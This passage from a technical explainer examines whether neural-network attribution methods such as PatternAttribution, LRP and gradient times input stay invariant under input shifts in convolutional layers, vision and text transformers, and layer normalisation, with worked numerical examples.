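PatternAttribution has an additional problem in convolutional layers. In the original perceptron, the covariance between a pixel and a neuron ignores any constant added to that pixel. A convolutional layer would naturally use one pattern per kernel, shared by all positions like the weights, and estimate it from patches taken all over the image. If the shift varies, the patches no longer all receive the same constant. The pooled covariance between the patch x and the output y changes by

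cov(mₚ, ȳₚ)

where mₚ is the piece of the shift at position p, ȳₚ is the neuron's average output there, and the covariance runs over positions. Suppose there are two positions with average outputs of 0 and 1, and the shift adds 1 to one pixel of the patch at the second position only. That pixel's covariance with the output rises by 0.25, although the network behaves as before.

Digits have most of their strokes near the middle of the image, so the average output of a stroke detector varies with position. Re-estimating the patterns from cat-shifted data could therefore change them, even with a true covariance. The cat experiment couldn't show this effect because it used a perceptron. A uniform shift doesn't cause the problem, at least away from the padding, and subtracting each pixel's mean before estimating the patterns removes the problem entirely.

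### Transformers that read images

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and a single linear layer turns each patch into a vector. Many versions then add a learned position vector, so that the network knows where each patch came from:

hₚ = Wxₚ + b + vₚ

Here xₚ contains the pixels of patch p, W the shared weights and vₚ the position vector. A shift changes hₚ by Wmₚ. To cancel it, we can subtract the same amount from the position vector:

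vₚ → vₚ − Wmₚ

The position vectors act as the separate biases that a convolutional layer lacks. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph split into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 196 of them. The patches usually don't overlap or extend past the edge of the photograph, so no padding is needed. This kind of transformer is a better subject for the test than a convolutional network because the full MNIST experiment, including the part with the cat image, carries over to it exactly.

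The result for LRP also carries over to transformers. LRP needs extra rules there for attention, the step in which patches exchange information, and for normalisation. These rules operate on the patch vectors and what comes after them, which are identical in the two networks. As in a perceptron, only the last step, from the patch vectors to the pixels, can introduce a difference. The z-rule therefore fails the test, while the w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule with shifted bounds pass.

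### Transformers that read text

Text has no brightness scale. A language model receives a list of token numbers, each identifying a word or part of a word, and looks up an embedding vector for each token. Subtracting 1 from the token numbers would replace each token with its neighbour in the vocabulary list. Quantus added initial support for text-classification transformers in version 0.6.0, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, but its Input Invariance metric is listed as suitable only for images, tables and time series.

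The closest equivalent is to add the same vector m to every token's embedding. Some language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, add a position vector to each embedding, and subtracting m from all the position vectors cancels the shift:

(e + m) + (v − m) = e + v

Everything the network computes from this sum stays the same, but the explanation can divide relevance differently between the word and its position. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 0.6, the matching coordinate of the position vector is 0.4, and their sum has a relevance of 1. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to the values gives the word 0.6 and the position 0.4. Adding m = 1 to the embedding coordinate and subtracting it from the position coordinate changes both the values and the shares to 1.6 and −0.6. The simplest way to avoid this is to assign the relevance of the whole sum to the token.

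Models that encode position differently, for example by rotating vectors inside the attention step, have no position vector that can be adjusted to cancel the shift m. Correcting the biases of the first attention layer isn't enough in these models, because skip connections carry the shift past that layer to later ones.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which removes some shifts by itself. It takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It usually then applies a learned scale and bias, which don't affect the argument. The vector (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). Adding 5 to both coordinates gives (6, 8), which also becomes (−1, 1).

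A bias after the normalisation can't cancel a shift that differs between coordinates, because such a shift can change the normalised vector for one input and not for another. For example, adding (3, 0) turns (1, 3) into (4, 3), which flips the normalised vector from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The same shift turns (1, 9) into (4, 9), but the normalised vector stays (−1, 1). The correction therefore has to come before the normalisation, as it does with the position vectors.

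Many recent language models use a simpler version of layer normalization that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it doesn't remove even a shift that is equal in all coordinates.

In a transformer that applies full layer normalisation before every layer and again before the output, adding the same number c to all the coordinates of an embedding has no effect on the output. Here the broad definition of input invariance applies literally, without a second network: the model ignores the transformation, so the explanation should too. Gradient times input passes if the user adds up the scores of each token's coordinates, as people usually do to get one score per word. Because the output doesn't respond when all the coordinates rise together, the coordinates' gradients add up to zero. The token's total score therefore changes by

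c × Σ gradients = 0

The scores of the individual coordinates still change.

This can break down when an explanation method modifies the gradient. PyHealth, a Python library for healthcare models, includes a replacement for layer normalisation that gives the same output but treats the "normalization statistics as constants" when it computes gradients. The rule comes from a method called GIM. Whether a rule of this kind passes depends on which statistics it holds constant. Suppose the next layer reads only the first coordinate of the normalised vector, so the output is −1 for both (1, 3) and (6, 8). Multiplying the gradient by the vector and adding up the coordinates gives:

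| Held constant | Gradient | Score for (1, 3) | Score for (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −1 |
| Mean and standard deviation | (1, 0) | 1 | 6 |

With nothing held constant, the score is zero because normalising two numbers always gives −1 and 1 in some order, even after a small change to either number. Holding only the standard deviation constant gives a score that equals the output and doesn't change with the shift. If the mean is also held constant, it becomes a hidden bias, −2 for the first vector and −7 for the second, which the token's score doesn't include. The z-rule fails on pixels in the same way. A developer can avoid the problem here by letting the gradient pass through the mean.
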